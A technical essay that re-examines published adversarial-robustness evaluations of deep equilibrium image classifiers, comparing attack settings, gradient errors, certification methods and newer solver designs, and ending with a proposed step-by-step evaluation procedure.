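Plotting the loss around an image could help and takes little compute. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) re-examines a defence for ordinary networks and finds that two existing tests would have shown that its original evaluation was untrustworthy. In a related check, the evaluator plots the loss over a plane spanned by the direction from the image to a known adversarial example and a random direction at right angles to it. For that defence, the plot was full of spikes and local minima, where a gradient method gets stuck. The plot needs only forward passes, so an inexact gradient cannot distort it, and SQUARE could supply the adversarial example. Yang and colleagues published no such plot for a DEQ.

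### The search over 144 attacks

In 2023, Yang and colleagues tested new models with a much wider search. They ran 144 versions of PGD-10, unrolling from each of the eight solver states for one to nine steps, with damping of 0.5 or none (8 × 9 × 2). For each model, they reported the lowest accuracy under any of these versions.

Yang and colleagues tested models with about 10 million parameters, trained adversarially with either standard PGD or TRADES, which also penalises differences between the predictions on clean and attacked images. For each method, they tested a baseline, a model that adjusts its own input at test time ("input updates"), a model trained with the loss at randomly chosen solver states ("random-state loss"), and a model with both changes.

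| Training | Model | Ready-made PGD-10 (%) | Strongest of 144 (%) | Difference (points) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | Baseline | 50.55 | 49.45 | 1.10 | 47.58 |
| PGD | Input updates | 53.01 | 51.62 | 1.39 | 49.31 |
| PGD | Random-state loss | 51.05 | 48.18 | 2.87 | 48.09 |
| PGD | Both | 54.91 | 49.22 | 5.69 | 43.79 |
| TRADES | Baseline | 51.92 | 50.46 | 1.46 | 50.33 |
| TRADES | Input updates | 53.74 | 51.41 | 2.33 | 50.52 |
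| TRADES | Random-state loss | 52.67 | 51.10 | 1.57 | 49.64 |
| TRADES | Both | 56.09 | 55.18 | 0.91 | 51.50 |

The strongest intermediate attack was 0.91 to 5.69 points stronger than the ready-made one. AutoAttack was now stronger than PGD in every row. Yang and colleagues credit this to the search, which let them avoid very inaccurate gradients. AutoAttack's advantage over PGD still varied from 0.09 to 5.43 points.

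The PGD-trained model with both changes (fourth row) appears the most robust of its group under ready-made PGD-10, at 54.91%, but is the least robust under AutoAttack, at 43.79%. An evaluator using only the ready-made attack would have picked the worst of the four models and overstated its robustness by 11 points.

For the other models, the ready-made attack was off by far less than in 2022, when a better-aimed attack reduced the early-state defence from 51.90% to 29.38%. The search was no weaker than in 2022, since it included that year's strongest attack, a single undamped step from $z_1$. The gap shrank because the models predicted from a later state. In 2022 the smaller model predicted from $z_3$, far from the end of the solve. In 2023 all the models predicted from the second-to-last intermediate state, so a gradient taken at the final state was already nearly correct. The small differences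 therefore do not show that ready-made attacks are good enough for a model that exits early.

The choice of exit may also explain why the results on damping differ between 2022 and 2023. In 2022, the best attack on $z_3$ used no damping. In 2023, in a test on the TRADES model with both changes, damping of 0.5 was stronger at every starting state. Yang and colleagues suggest that damped unrolling gives a more accurate gradient as the number of steps grows. An attack on a late state needs several steps because that state includes a lot of feedback, while an attack on $z_3$ from $z_1$ has only two solver steps to reproduce.

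The strongest attacks started from the middle states, $z_3$ to $z_5$, but the starting state made little difference. On the TRADES model with both changes, accuracy under the best attack from each of the eight states ranged from 55.18% to 55.68%. The 55.68% comes from an attack that takes five damped steps after the eighth state. On the stated settings this should be the ready-made attack, but accuracy under the ready-made attack is 56.09% in the main results. If they are the same attack, two runs of it can differ by about 0.4 points, nearly half of the smallest difference in the table.

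### One more unrolled step

Yang and colleagues then reused seven of the strongest PGD settings in two other attacks on the TRADES model with both changes. The attacks were SQUARE and APGD, the variant of PGD in AutoAttack that adjusts its step size, here with the ordinary cross-entropy loss.

| Starting state | Unrolled steps | PGD-10 (%) | APGD (%) | SQUARE, 1,000 images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
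| $z_3$ | 4 | 55.36 | 56.75 | 67.23 |
| $z_3$ | 5 | 55.18 | 53.29 | 67.00 |
| $z_3$ | 6 | 55.24 | 56.95 | 67.28 |
| $z_3$ | 7 | 55.35 | 57.07 | 67.13 |
| $z_4$ | 5 | 55.24 | 53.38 | 66.65 |
| $z_5$ | 5 | 55.53 | 53.92 | 67.00 |
| $z_6$ | 5 | 55.59 | 53.91 | 66.75 |

Unrolling from $z_3$ for six steps instead of five changed PGD's result by 0.06 points and APGD's by 3.66 points, from 53.29% to 56.95%. APGD beat PGD in all four settings with five steps and lost to it in the other three. Yang and colleagues conclude that APGD is stronger than PGD, and they take the similarity of results across settings as a sign of a robust defence. The results are similar for PGD, but for APGD they depend heavily on the number of steps.

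It is unclear why five steps should be special. Training unrolls five steps, so the model may have learned to make the loss meaningful only at that length. The software may also always use five steps to compute the loss value that sets APGD's step size, which would make that value disagree with the gradient at any other length. PGD ignores the value of the loss, so neither problem would affect it much.

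Whatever its cause, the sensitivity is larger than the DEQ's lead over an ordinary network. Under AutoAttack, the TRADES model with both changes kept 51.50% accuracy and a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES kept 49.14%, a difference of 2.36 points. Yang and colleagues ran AutoAttack with five steps from $z_3$, the strongest setting for PGD. This was fortunate, because with six steps from the same state APGD would have looked weaker than PGD, as AutoAttack usually did in 2022. But a setting's rank under PGD is a poor predictor of its rank under APGD. Six steps from $z_3$ tied for second place under PGD and came second to last under APGD, so the strongest setting for APGD may be one of the 137 that they did not report for it.

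### Transferred attacks, SQUARE and the input updates

Yang and colleagues also attacked the four TRADES models with images made for one another, again taking the lowest accuracy over all 144 attacks. If a model loses more accuracy on these images than on images made for it, its own gradients are probably misleading.

| Model under attack | Images made for baseline | For input updates | For random-state loss | For both |
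|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 50.46 | 50.73 | 56.66 | 57.37 |
| Input updates | 51.58 | 51.41 | 55.60 | 56.09 |
| Random-state loss | 60.00 | 60.24 | 51.10 | 52.89 |
| Both | 59.87 | 60.06 | 55.19 | 55.18 |

Every model was weakest against its own attack, as an evaluator would hope, but the test is narrow. The input updates happen only at test time, so the four models are two sets of trained weights, each with and without the updates. Both sets have the same architecture and nearly the same training, and both were attacked with the same kind of approximate gradient. Adversarial images made for an ordinary network would be a more independent test, since that network's gradients would not come from a solver.

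The last row also bears on the input updates. After every second solver step, a model with input updates changes the image in ten small gradient steps that make its own prediction less uncertain. It may change each colour value by up to 8/255, the same limit as the attacker's. The attacks did not differentiate through these changes. Yang and colleagues considered BPDA, the smooth backward-pass approximation that Athalye and colleagues had used, but judged it unnecessary because the updates are part of the forward pass only. They cited earlier guidance on evaluating test-time defences.

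The transfer results give some reason to doubt that decision. Adversarial images made for the model with random-state loss but no input updates left that model with 51.10% accuracy. The same images left the model with both changes at 55.19%, so the updates raised accuracy by about 4 points. Images made with the updates running should have removed some of that gain, but they left accuracy at 55.18%, only 0.01 points lower. Either the updates give an attacker nothing to exploit, or the attack did not make use of them. Only an attack that differentiates through the updates, or approximates them in the backward pass, could show which explanation is right.

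SQUARE left accuracy at about 67%, 12 points higher than PGD did, which is normal for a model with useful gradients. Yang and colleagues used only 1,000 test images because of limited time, but the resulting sampling error of about 1.5 points is far too small to explain the gap. The result is less reassuring because SQUARE had cut the smaller 2022 model's accuracy to 45.34%, and the rise of more than 21 points is much larger than the change under any other attack. The 2023 paper also gives no query limit, and a low one could produce this result. With input updates the model classifies 11.7 images per second, against 94.9 without them, so 5,000 queries on each of the 10,000 test images could take up to 49 days.

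Second, SQUARE uses no gradients, so the starting state and the number of unrolled steps should not affect it. Its results still vary between 66.65% and 67.28%, a difference of about six images. The random choice of squares could easily explain that. But if the settings did affect the results, SQUARE's scores came from the unrolled state instead of the state the model uses for its predictions, so it was attacking the wrong output.

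### Tests that are still missing

The scores from both years are the lowest average accuracy under any single attack. A worst-case score would count an image as correct only if every attack failed on it, so it could be lower. Two attacks that each leave 55% accuracy could together leave anything between 10% and 55%, depending on how many of the same images they succeed on. Yang and colleagues could have calculated the worst case across the 144 PGD attacks without running new ones, using only a record of which images each attack succeeded on.

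The reported attacks did not backpropagate through the whole solver either. Memory limits are an unlikely reason, because unrolling for nine steps already stores the activations of nine layer applications and the solver takes only eight steps, though Broyden's corrections would also need some storage.

The figures also come from single training runs, without error bars. The baseline in the 2023 table looks like a repeat of the 2022 model, but it trained for 210 epochs instead of 150 and predicted from a different state. Yang and colleagues also found that with the 2022 weight of 0.4 on the Jacobian penalty, training with PGD became unstable and gave worse robustness. Raising the weight to 2.0 helped, while with TRADES the weight made little difference. Since the group's own setting did not carry over reliably to its second project, repeated runs may differ by more than the one or two points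 that separate DEQs from ordinary networks.

In both 2022 and 2023, the group chose checkpoints by their accuracy under ready-made PGD-10, which overestimated the robust accuracy of the PGD-trained model with both changes by 11 points. Choosing them by accuracy under the strongest of a few intermediate-state attacks would have been safer.

All the experiments used CIFAR-10 and an l-infinity budget of 8/255. The group left out ImageNet in 2022 for lack of time and left larger benchmarks to future work in 2023. Larger images change the ratio of pixels to state values and may need more solver steps. The 2022 results have no clear trend with the number of steps, so they can't be used to predict the effect of those extra steps.

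One result gives some evidence against the most serious concern, that the solver breaks down only on attacked images. In 2023, Yang and colleagues compared an adversarially trained model's relative error at the final state on clean and attacked images, and the two distributions were similar. The 2023 models therefore do not seem to repeat the failure of the exact-trained (8/7) model, at least under the attacks the group tried.

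### Has anyone else repeated the tests?

As of October 2026, no other group appears to have published a re-evaluation of the 2022 or 2023 models. Later papers mostly cite the results or study a related problem. *How Robust Are Energy-Based Models Trained With Equilibrium Propagation?* raises the same concern about approximate gradients but studies a different family of models. *Certified Robustness for Deep Equilibrium Models via Serialized Random Smoothing* (2024) cites both papers but uses proofs instead of attacks. Random smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and proves how far an attacker must move the image to change the majority vote. This gives a lower bound on worst-case accuracy, but only for the smoothed classifier, so it does not show how far the scores above are from the worst case. In *Lipschitz Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models*, Sato and Iiduka (2026) redesign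 the layer to guarantee that the solver converges, and measure the gain in speed and the loss in clean accuracy.

The closest thing to an outside test is the evaluation of a defence in *Lyapunov-Stable Deep Equilibrium Models* (Chu, Wei and colleagues, 2024). The defence adds a module that makes the fixed points provably stable, meaning that a slightly disturbed state returns to the same point. Chu, Wei and colleagues attacked the defended models with PGD and a closely related iterative sign attack, using at most ten steps of size 1/255. The figures below are for models without adversarial training, attacked with PGD on CIFAR-10.

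| Model | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | 6/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DEQ (%) | 87.71 | 33.37 | 22.87 | 16.81 | 11.12 |
| With stability module (%) | 87.80 | 47.09 | 46.94 | 46.70 | 46.12 |

The stability module appears to add 35 points at 8/255. But the defended model loses more than 40 points at the smallest budget, 2/255, and only one more at 8/255, while the ordinary DEQ loses another 22 over the same range. Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs, one of which is that a larger budget barely increases the attack's success. It could mean that the attack stalls soon after it begins, or that the images still classified correctly at 2/255 lie in wide stable regions. Running SQUARE at 8/255 would be a simple way to find out, as it was for the exact-trained (8/7) model.

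## Can the dependence on inexact gradients be removed?

Some newer designs reduce the forward, backward and function errors in an attacker's gradient, although they were mostly meant to make training more efficient or predictions faster. Some solvers now allow exact differentiation, and some layers guarantee that the solver converges. Other researchers have proved robustness without using gradients.

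### Differentiating the computation that ran

An attacker can already avoid all three errors on any DEQ by storing every solver step and backpropagating through them. Training this way would give up the constant memory that DEQs were designed for. In *Reversible Deep Equilibrium Models*, McCallum, Arora and Foster avoid the storage with a solver whose steps can run backwards. It keeps two copies of the state, y and z, starts both at zero, and updates them in turn:

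$$y_{n+1} = (1-\beta)\,y_n + \beta f(z_n; x), \qquad z_{n+1} = (1-\beta)\,z_n + \beta f(y_{n+1}; x).$$

The number β sets how far each update moves, as λ does in damping. Since the second update uses the new y, which is still available afterwards, simple arithmetic undoes the step:

$$z_n = \frac{z_{n+1} - \beta f(y_{n+1}; x)}{1-\beta}, \qquad y_n = \frac{y_{n+1} - \beta f(z_n; x)}{1-\beta}.$$

The backward pass starts from the final pair, recovers the pair before it, backpropagates through that step, and repeats until it reaches the start. It applies the layer again at every step, but its memory use doesn't grow with the number of steps.

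Suppose f(z; x) = 0.5z + x, with x = 1 and β = 0.5. Starting from (0, 0), the pair (y, z) moves to (0.5, 0.625) and then to about (0.906, 1.039). If the model stops after these two steps and classifies z, then z is about 1.039x, and its true slope in x is about 1.039. Reversible backpropagation gives this slope exactly, while the implicit formula gives 2, the slope of a fixed point that the model hasn't reached.

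The method therefore removes backward and function error. The forward solve can still be unfinished, but this no longer makes the gradient wrong, because it is the gradient of the unfinished computation. The state may still be far from equilibrium. If the layer is a contraction with factor k, each step multiplies the distance to the fixed point by at most |1 − β| + βk. With k = 0.9 and β = 0.5, four steps (eight applications of the layer) are only guaranteed to remove about 19% of the distance.

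Rounding is the remaining source of error. Undoing a step divides by 1 − β, which at β = 0.9 multiplies any existing error by ten. Six steps could multiply it by a million, so 32-bit arithmetic might leave an error of several per cent. McCallum and colleagues do the solver's additions and subtractions in 64-bit precision and recommend values of β between 0.5 and 0.9.

| Task | Model | Parameters | Layer evaluations | Result |
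|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103, perplexity (lower is better) | DEQ | 98 million | 30 | 24.0 |
| | DEQ with Jacobian penalty | 98 million | 12 | 24.9 |
| | Reversible DEQ | 94 million | 8 | 23.4 |
| | Reversible DEQ | 94 million | 12 | 23.2 |
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | Multiscale DEQ | 10 million | 15 | 93.8% |
| | Multiscale DEQ with Jacobian penalty | 10 million | 6 | 93.1% |
| | Reversible DEQ | 5 million | 5 | 93.8% |
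| | Reversible DEQ | 10 million | 8 | 94.4% |

McCallum and colleagues suspect that exact gradients explain most of the improvement. The CIFAR-10 results can't show whether this is true, because the reversible model also has a different architecture, with a separate equilibrium block at each image scale and ordinary layers between them. Training the same model with the implicit gradient would be a cleaner test.

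Their experiments measure perplexity and clean accuracy but include no attacks. Still, the robustness of a reversible DEQ would be easier to test than that of the models Yang and colleagues attacked. To attack an intermediate state, the attacker starts the backward pass at that state. For the ensemble defence, the attacker can compute the loss gradient at the averaged state and add each state's share of it as the backward pass recovers that state. One pass then gives the exact gradient of the defended loss, which the 2022 attacks on the ensemble lacked.

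An exact gradient doesn't guarantee a strong attack. The networks that Tramèr and colleagues studied had exact gradients, but adversarial training still gave them a sharply curved loss that masked their weaknesses. Reversible models trained on weak attacks could develop the same problem.

### Guaranteeing that the solver converges

If the solver always gets close to a unique fixed point, forward error becomes small and the deployed function nearly matches the one that the implicit formula differentiates. A *monotone* DEQ achieves this by restricting its weights. Its layer is f(z; x) = σ(Wz + Ux + b), where σ is an activation function such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The designer builds W from two freely chosen matrices A and B and a number m > 0:

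$$W = (1-m)I - A^\top A + B - B^\top.$$

For any vector $v$, this makes $v^\top(I-W)v$ equal to $m\lVert v\rVert^2 + \lVert Av\rVert^2$, which is at least $m\lVert v\rVert^2$. This bound guarantees exactly one fixed point for every image.

The layer doesn't have to be a contraction. For example, f(z; x) = ReLU(−3z + x) with x = 1 meets the condition and has its only fixed point at 0.25, but plain iteration from zero alternates between 0 and 1. Damped iteration with λ = 0.25 reaches the fixed point in one step. Monotone models therefore need suitable solver step sizes as well as suitable weights.

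Restricting a DEQ to be monotone lowers its accuracy for a given size. In the CIFAR-10 comparison that McCallum and colleagues compiled, a monotone model with 854,000 parameters reached 82.0%, while an unrestricted single-scale DEQ reached 82.2% with 170,000. A multiscale monotone model reached 89.0% with a million parameters and 20 layer evaluations, while an unrestricted one reached 87.1% with 170,000 parameters and 15 evaluations.

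Sato and Iiduka instead make the layer a contraction. They control its Lipschitz constant L, the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two states. If L is below 1, the fixed point is unique and plain iteration reaches it from any starting state. They made four main changes to the standard multiscale layer:

- Its normalisation step divides by the standard deviation, which can stretch differences by a factor of over 300 when the values are nearly equal. They subtract the mean and skip the division.
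- They lower the slope of the ReLU activation.
- After each training update, they shrink any convolution weights that stretch their input by more than a set factor.
- They replace residual connections, which add a block's input to its output, with weighted averages of the two.

The Lipschitz constant of the backward system can't exceed that of the forward layer, so the backward solver converges too. These were the results on CIFAR-10 with 10 million parameters:

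| Model | Accuracy (%) | Forward steps at test time | Training speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary multiscale DEQ | 93.23 | 18.0 | 1.00× |
| L = 14.43 | 93.73 | 15.5 | 1.28× |
| L = 1.0 | 91.44 | 4.8 | 3.33× |
| L = 0.03 | 90.47 | 2.0 | 4.75× |

Only the model in the last row has L clearly below 1, and it is almost 3 points less accurate than the ordinary DEQ. The normalisation matters most. When Sato and Iiduka put standard normalisation back into the L = 1.0 model, the solver used all 18 steps again and training was slightly slower than for the ordinary DEQ.

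With L = 0.03, applying the layer once to the zero state gives a result within 3% of the fixed point, relative to the fixed point's length. The model's guarantee comes from having almost no feedback, which makes it close to an ordinary network with one complicated layer. The one-step gradient's adjoint state is also within 3% of the exact one. Yet training with the one-step gradient reduced accuracy from 90.47% to 87.26%. A 3% error hardly explains such a drop, so something else in the training probably differed.

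The main benefit for an evaluator is that the bound on L holds for every image, so an attacker can't find one on which plain iteration fails to converge, as could happen in a general DEQ. This doesn't make the model robust. Sato and Iiduka bound the layer's response to the state but not to the image, so a change in the image can still move the fixed point by a much larger amount. They measured speed and clean accuracy, so the effect on robust accuracy is unknown.

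### Training a second network to skip the solver

*Consistency Deep Equilibrium Models* (Lin, Ling and colleagues, 2026) keeps the original model as a teacher and trains a second network, the student, to jump to the teacher's answer. The teacher runs its solver from zero on each training input and saves every state. The student has its own weights and the teacher's architecture, plus a small addition that indicates how far along the solve it is. One part of the training loss trains the student to map any saved state straight to the teacher's final state. Another trains it to give the same answer from neighbouring states, which keeps it stable when it runs for several steps. A third uses the correct labels.

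On ImageNet, with 18 million parameters, the student reached 47.12% accuracy in one step, 58.28% in two and 74.04% in eight. An ordinary multiscale DEQ of the same size reached 1.44%, 9.70% and 71.29%. The comparison favours the student at one and two steps, because the ordinary DEQ was trained with longer solves. HRNet-W18-C, a conventional network with 21 million parameters, reached 76.8%. In language modelling on WikiText-103, the student's perplexity was 47.90 after one step and 26.43 after eight, while a conventional transformer of similar size reached 24.3.

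A one-step student is an ordinary feedforward network, because its formula gives the starting state zero weight and returns the network's output. An eight-step student is still a short, fixed computation. An attacker can backpropagate through either one exactly and has no equilibrium equation to solve, so all three errors disappear.

An attacker who uses the teacher's gradient is again using an inexact gradient, because the teacher and student have different weights. The training loss compares the two networks' states on training inputs, but not how those states respond to changes in the input. A student can therefore match its teacher on every training image and still be vulnerable to different perturbations, so the teacher's robust accuracy is weak evidence of the student's. Lin and colleagues report clean performance and speed, and the student needs its own evaluation under attack.

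### Do fewer steps narrow the gap?

Redesigning the layer so that the solver needs fewer steps can narrow the gap between the deployed function and the one that the implicit formula differentiates, but stopping the same solver earlier widens it. For the layer f(z; x) = az + x and plain iteration from zero, the state after n steps has a slope in x that is $1 - a^n$ times the fixed point's slope. With a = 0.9, the slope is 15% too small after 18 steps and 59% too small after five. With a = 0.03, it is only 0.09% too small after two steps.

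With several pixels, the gap can also change the gradient's signs, as in the two-pixel contraction that stopped after three steps. But backpropagating through the whole computation always takes less time and memory when there are fewer steps, so an attacker has little reason to use the implicit formula on a model that runs two to eight steps.

### Proving robustness with intervals

A certificate proves that no image within a given distance changes the prediction. It requires no attack, so an inexact gradient can't distort it. *Interval bound propagation* starts from the range that each pixel can take, such as its original value plus or minus 8/255, and computes a range for every state value. Wei and Kolter (2022), in *Certified Robustness for Deep Equilibrium Models via Interval Bound Propagation*, showed that the bounds for a DEQ are themselves the solution of a fixed-point equation. For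 a layer f(z; x) = σ(Wz + Ux + b), the upper bound $\bar z$ and the lower bound $\underline z$ satisfy

$$\begin{aligned}\bar z &= \sigma\big(W^+\bar z + W^-\underline z + U^+\bar x + U^-\underline x + b\big),\\ \underline z &= \sigma\big(W^+\underline z + W^-\bar z + U^+\underline x + U^-\bar x + b\big),\end{aligned}$$

where $W^+$ keeps only the positive weights and $W^-$ only the negative ones. A negative weight turns a low input into a high output, so the upper bound needs the lower bound of those inputs. Wei and Kolter restrict the weights of a monotone layer so that this solution always exists and is unique.

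These bounds are valid but can be loose. For f(z; x) = ReLU(−0.5z + x) with x between 0.9 and 1.1, the true fixed point is x/1.5, which lies between 0.60 and 0.73. The interval equations give 0.47 to 0.87, a range three times as wide, because they allow z to take different values on the two sides of the fixed-point equation.

Li, Wang and Lin (2022), in *CerDEQ*, derived the same kind of system independently and examined when it converges. They proved that the combined matrix of the two equations has a norm equal to the larger of ‖W‖ and ‖|W|‖, where |W| replaces every weight by its absolute value. So a layer can be a contraction while its bounds diverge. For example,

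$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.6 \\ -0.6 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

has a norm of about 0.85, but |W| has a norm of 1.2. Simply shrinking the weights until both norms are small makes the layer less expressive. Li and colleagues first make the rows of W orthogonal, which spreads its effect evenly over all directions, and then scale it down.

On CIFAR-10 with an l-infinity budget of 8/255, they certified 35.28% of test images. In a shorter training run, their model had 32.79% certified accuracy and 46.57% clean accuracy, compared with 31.19% and 43.36% for a seven-layer convolutional network. They reported 33.13% certified accuracy for Wei and Kolter's model, apparently in the same setting. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, they certified 5.55% of test images. The adversarially trained DEQs have clean accuracies of around 80%, so provable robustness at this budget currently comes with a loss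 of more than 30 points of clean accuracy.

Other exact methods are slower and have been tried on small models. *Semialgebraic Representation of Monotone Deep Equilibrium Models and Applications to Certification* (2021) expresses the layer as polynomial constraints and bounds the output by optimisation. Its tightest method took 1,350 seconds per image. At an l-infinity budget of 0.1, that method certified none of the first 100 test images and PGD found adversarial examples for 85, so it is unknown whether the other 15 are robust.

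### What an interval certificate assumes about the fixed point

The interval equations bound the true fixed point, but the deployed model computes its prediction from the state its solver returns. If the layer f is a contraction with factor L, the returned state ẑ is at most ‖f(ẑ; x) − ẑ‖/(1 − L) away from the fixed point. With a residual of 0.001 and L = 0.9, this bound is 0.01. The certificate carries over to the deployed model only if the gap between the class scores is larger than the change this error could cause. Li and colleagues use Anderson acceleration in the forward pass, so their certificates depend on it converging.

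The bound solver must converge as well. For f(z; x) = ReLU(0.9z + x) with x up to 1.1, the upper bound on the fixed point is 11, but one step of the interval equations from zero gives 1.1, which is not a valid upper bound.

Plain iteration can avoid both problems. If the deployed model runs n plain steps from zero, running the interval equations for n steps from zero bounds the state the model actually returns, whether or not either iteration has converged. This doesn't work for Broyden's method or Anderson acceleration, because they combine past states with weights that depend on the image.

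### Certificates from noisy copies

Randomised smoothing, which takes a majority vote over noisy copies of an image, also gives certificates. Let σ be the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise and p a lower bound on the probability of the winning class. The smoothed prediction can't change within an l2 distance of

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.64.

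In *Certified Robustness for Deep Equilibrium Models via Serialized Random Smoothing*, Gao, Hou and colleagues applied this to multiscale DEQs. They estimate p from 10,000 noisy copies of each image, and each copy needs its own solve. One CIFAR-10 image took 12.89 seconds and one ImageNet image took 88.33 seconds. The noisy copies are similar and have similar fixed points, so the solver can start each copy from the previous copy's final state and take only one to three steps.

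The shortcut violates the statistical assumption that the votes are independent. If the solver did nothing, every copy would repeat the first vote. Gao and colleagues therefore rerun a random sample of the copies with the full solver from zero. They use this sample to put an upper bound on the share of winning votes that would change under the full solver, and they discard that share before computing the radius. If 9,000 of 10,000 votes went to the winner and the bound is 5%, they count 8,550. With σ = 0.5, this lowers the radius from 0.64 to 0.53, ignoring the usual allowance for sampling error.

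The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 test images that each method certified at each l2 radius, with σ = 0.5. The percentage at radius 0 is the smoothed classifier's accuracy.

| Method | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEQ, 30 steps from zero | 67 | 55 | 45 | 23 | 12 | 12.89 |
| DEQ, 5 steps from zero | 50 | 41 | 32 | 15 | 6 | 2.59 |
| DEQ, 3 steps from the previous copy | 66 | 54 | 45 | 23 | 11 | 2.55 |
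| DEQ, 1 step from the previous copy | 63 | 53 | 45 | 22 | 12 | 1.79 |
| ResNet-110 | 65 | 54 | 41 | 23 | 9 | – |

On ImageNet with σ = 1.0, taking three steps from the previous copy certified 39% of images at radius 0.5 and 33% at radius 1.0, the same percentages as the full solver. The three-step method took 27.48 seconds per image.

These figures can't be compared directly with robust accuracy at 8/255. A change of 8/255 to every colour value has an l2 length of about 1.74, and the best method in the table certifies only 12% of images at 1.5. Certification at an l2 radius of 0.5 guarantees protection only against l-infinity changes of up to about 2.3/255.

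Lipschitz bounds can also give l2 certificates. Havens, Araujo and colleagues, in *Exploiting Connections between Lipschitz Structures for Certifiably Robust Deep Equilibrium Models*, study ways to build networks with a known limit on how fast their scores can change with the image. If no score changes by more than K times the length of the perturbation, the top two scores can't swap places until that length reaches their difference divided by 2K. Gao and colleagues compared published results of this kind with their own. At a radius of 72/255, the best Lipschitz-based model certified 46% of CIFAR-10 images, and their three-step method certified 56%. At 1.0, the figures were 11% and 25%. They caution that the methods aren't fully comparable, because a smoothing certificate can be wrong, here with a probability of at most one in a thousand per image.

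The smoothing theorem doesn't require the solver to reach equilibrium. It applies to any fixed function from images to classes, including a solver that stops after five steps, so the 5-step row in the table is as valid as the 30-step row. It doesn't apply to a solver that starts from the previous noisy copy's state, because each vote then depends on which copy came before. The corrected certificate therefore applies to the classifier that solves every noisy copy from zero.

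### A test procedure for equilibrium models

Most DEQs in use are neither reversible nor certified, so an evaluator still has to test them with attacks. The results above and the failures of 2022 suggest the following order.

1. **Check the solver on attacked images.** Record which state the model predicts from, then measure that state's relative error for each clean and each attacked image. An average could hide a few attacked images on which the solver failed. Since a small error can still leave the state far from the fixed point, solve again with several times as many steps. If many predictions change, the implicit formula describes a different function from the deployed one.

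2. **Compare several gradient estimates against the loss itself.** Compute the exact gradient, unrolled gradients from several starting states and, where memory allows, the gradient through every stored solver step. Take one small sign step along each and run the deployed model again. If the loss often falls, that estimate is misleading. This check needs only forward passes, though the step must be large enough for its effect to exceed the solver's tolerance. For reversible and few-step models, the gradient of the full computation can replace the other estimates.

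3. **Attack the state that predicts.** Take both the gradient and the loss value from that state. If the model averages its states, compute the loss at the average. Repeat the search over starting states, unrolling lengths and damping for each new model.

4. **Run a gradient-free attack on the deployed output.** SQUARE works for this, and the evaluator should report the number of queries. A thousand images are enough to reveal a failure like that of the exact-trained (8/7) model. If SQUARE succeeds on many images that the gradient attack missed, go back to step 2. Also try adversarial images made for an ordinary network.

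An image should count as robust only if it survives every attack. If the model also has a certificate, its certified accuracy is a lower bound on its accuracy under any attack within the certified radius. If such an attack pushes accuracy clearly below that bound, the solver didn't converge as the certificate assumed, or there is a bug in the attack code or the certification code.
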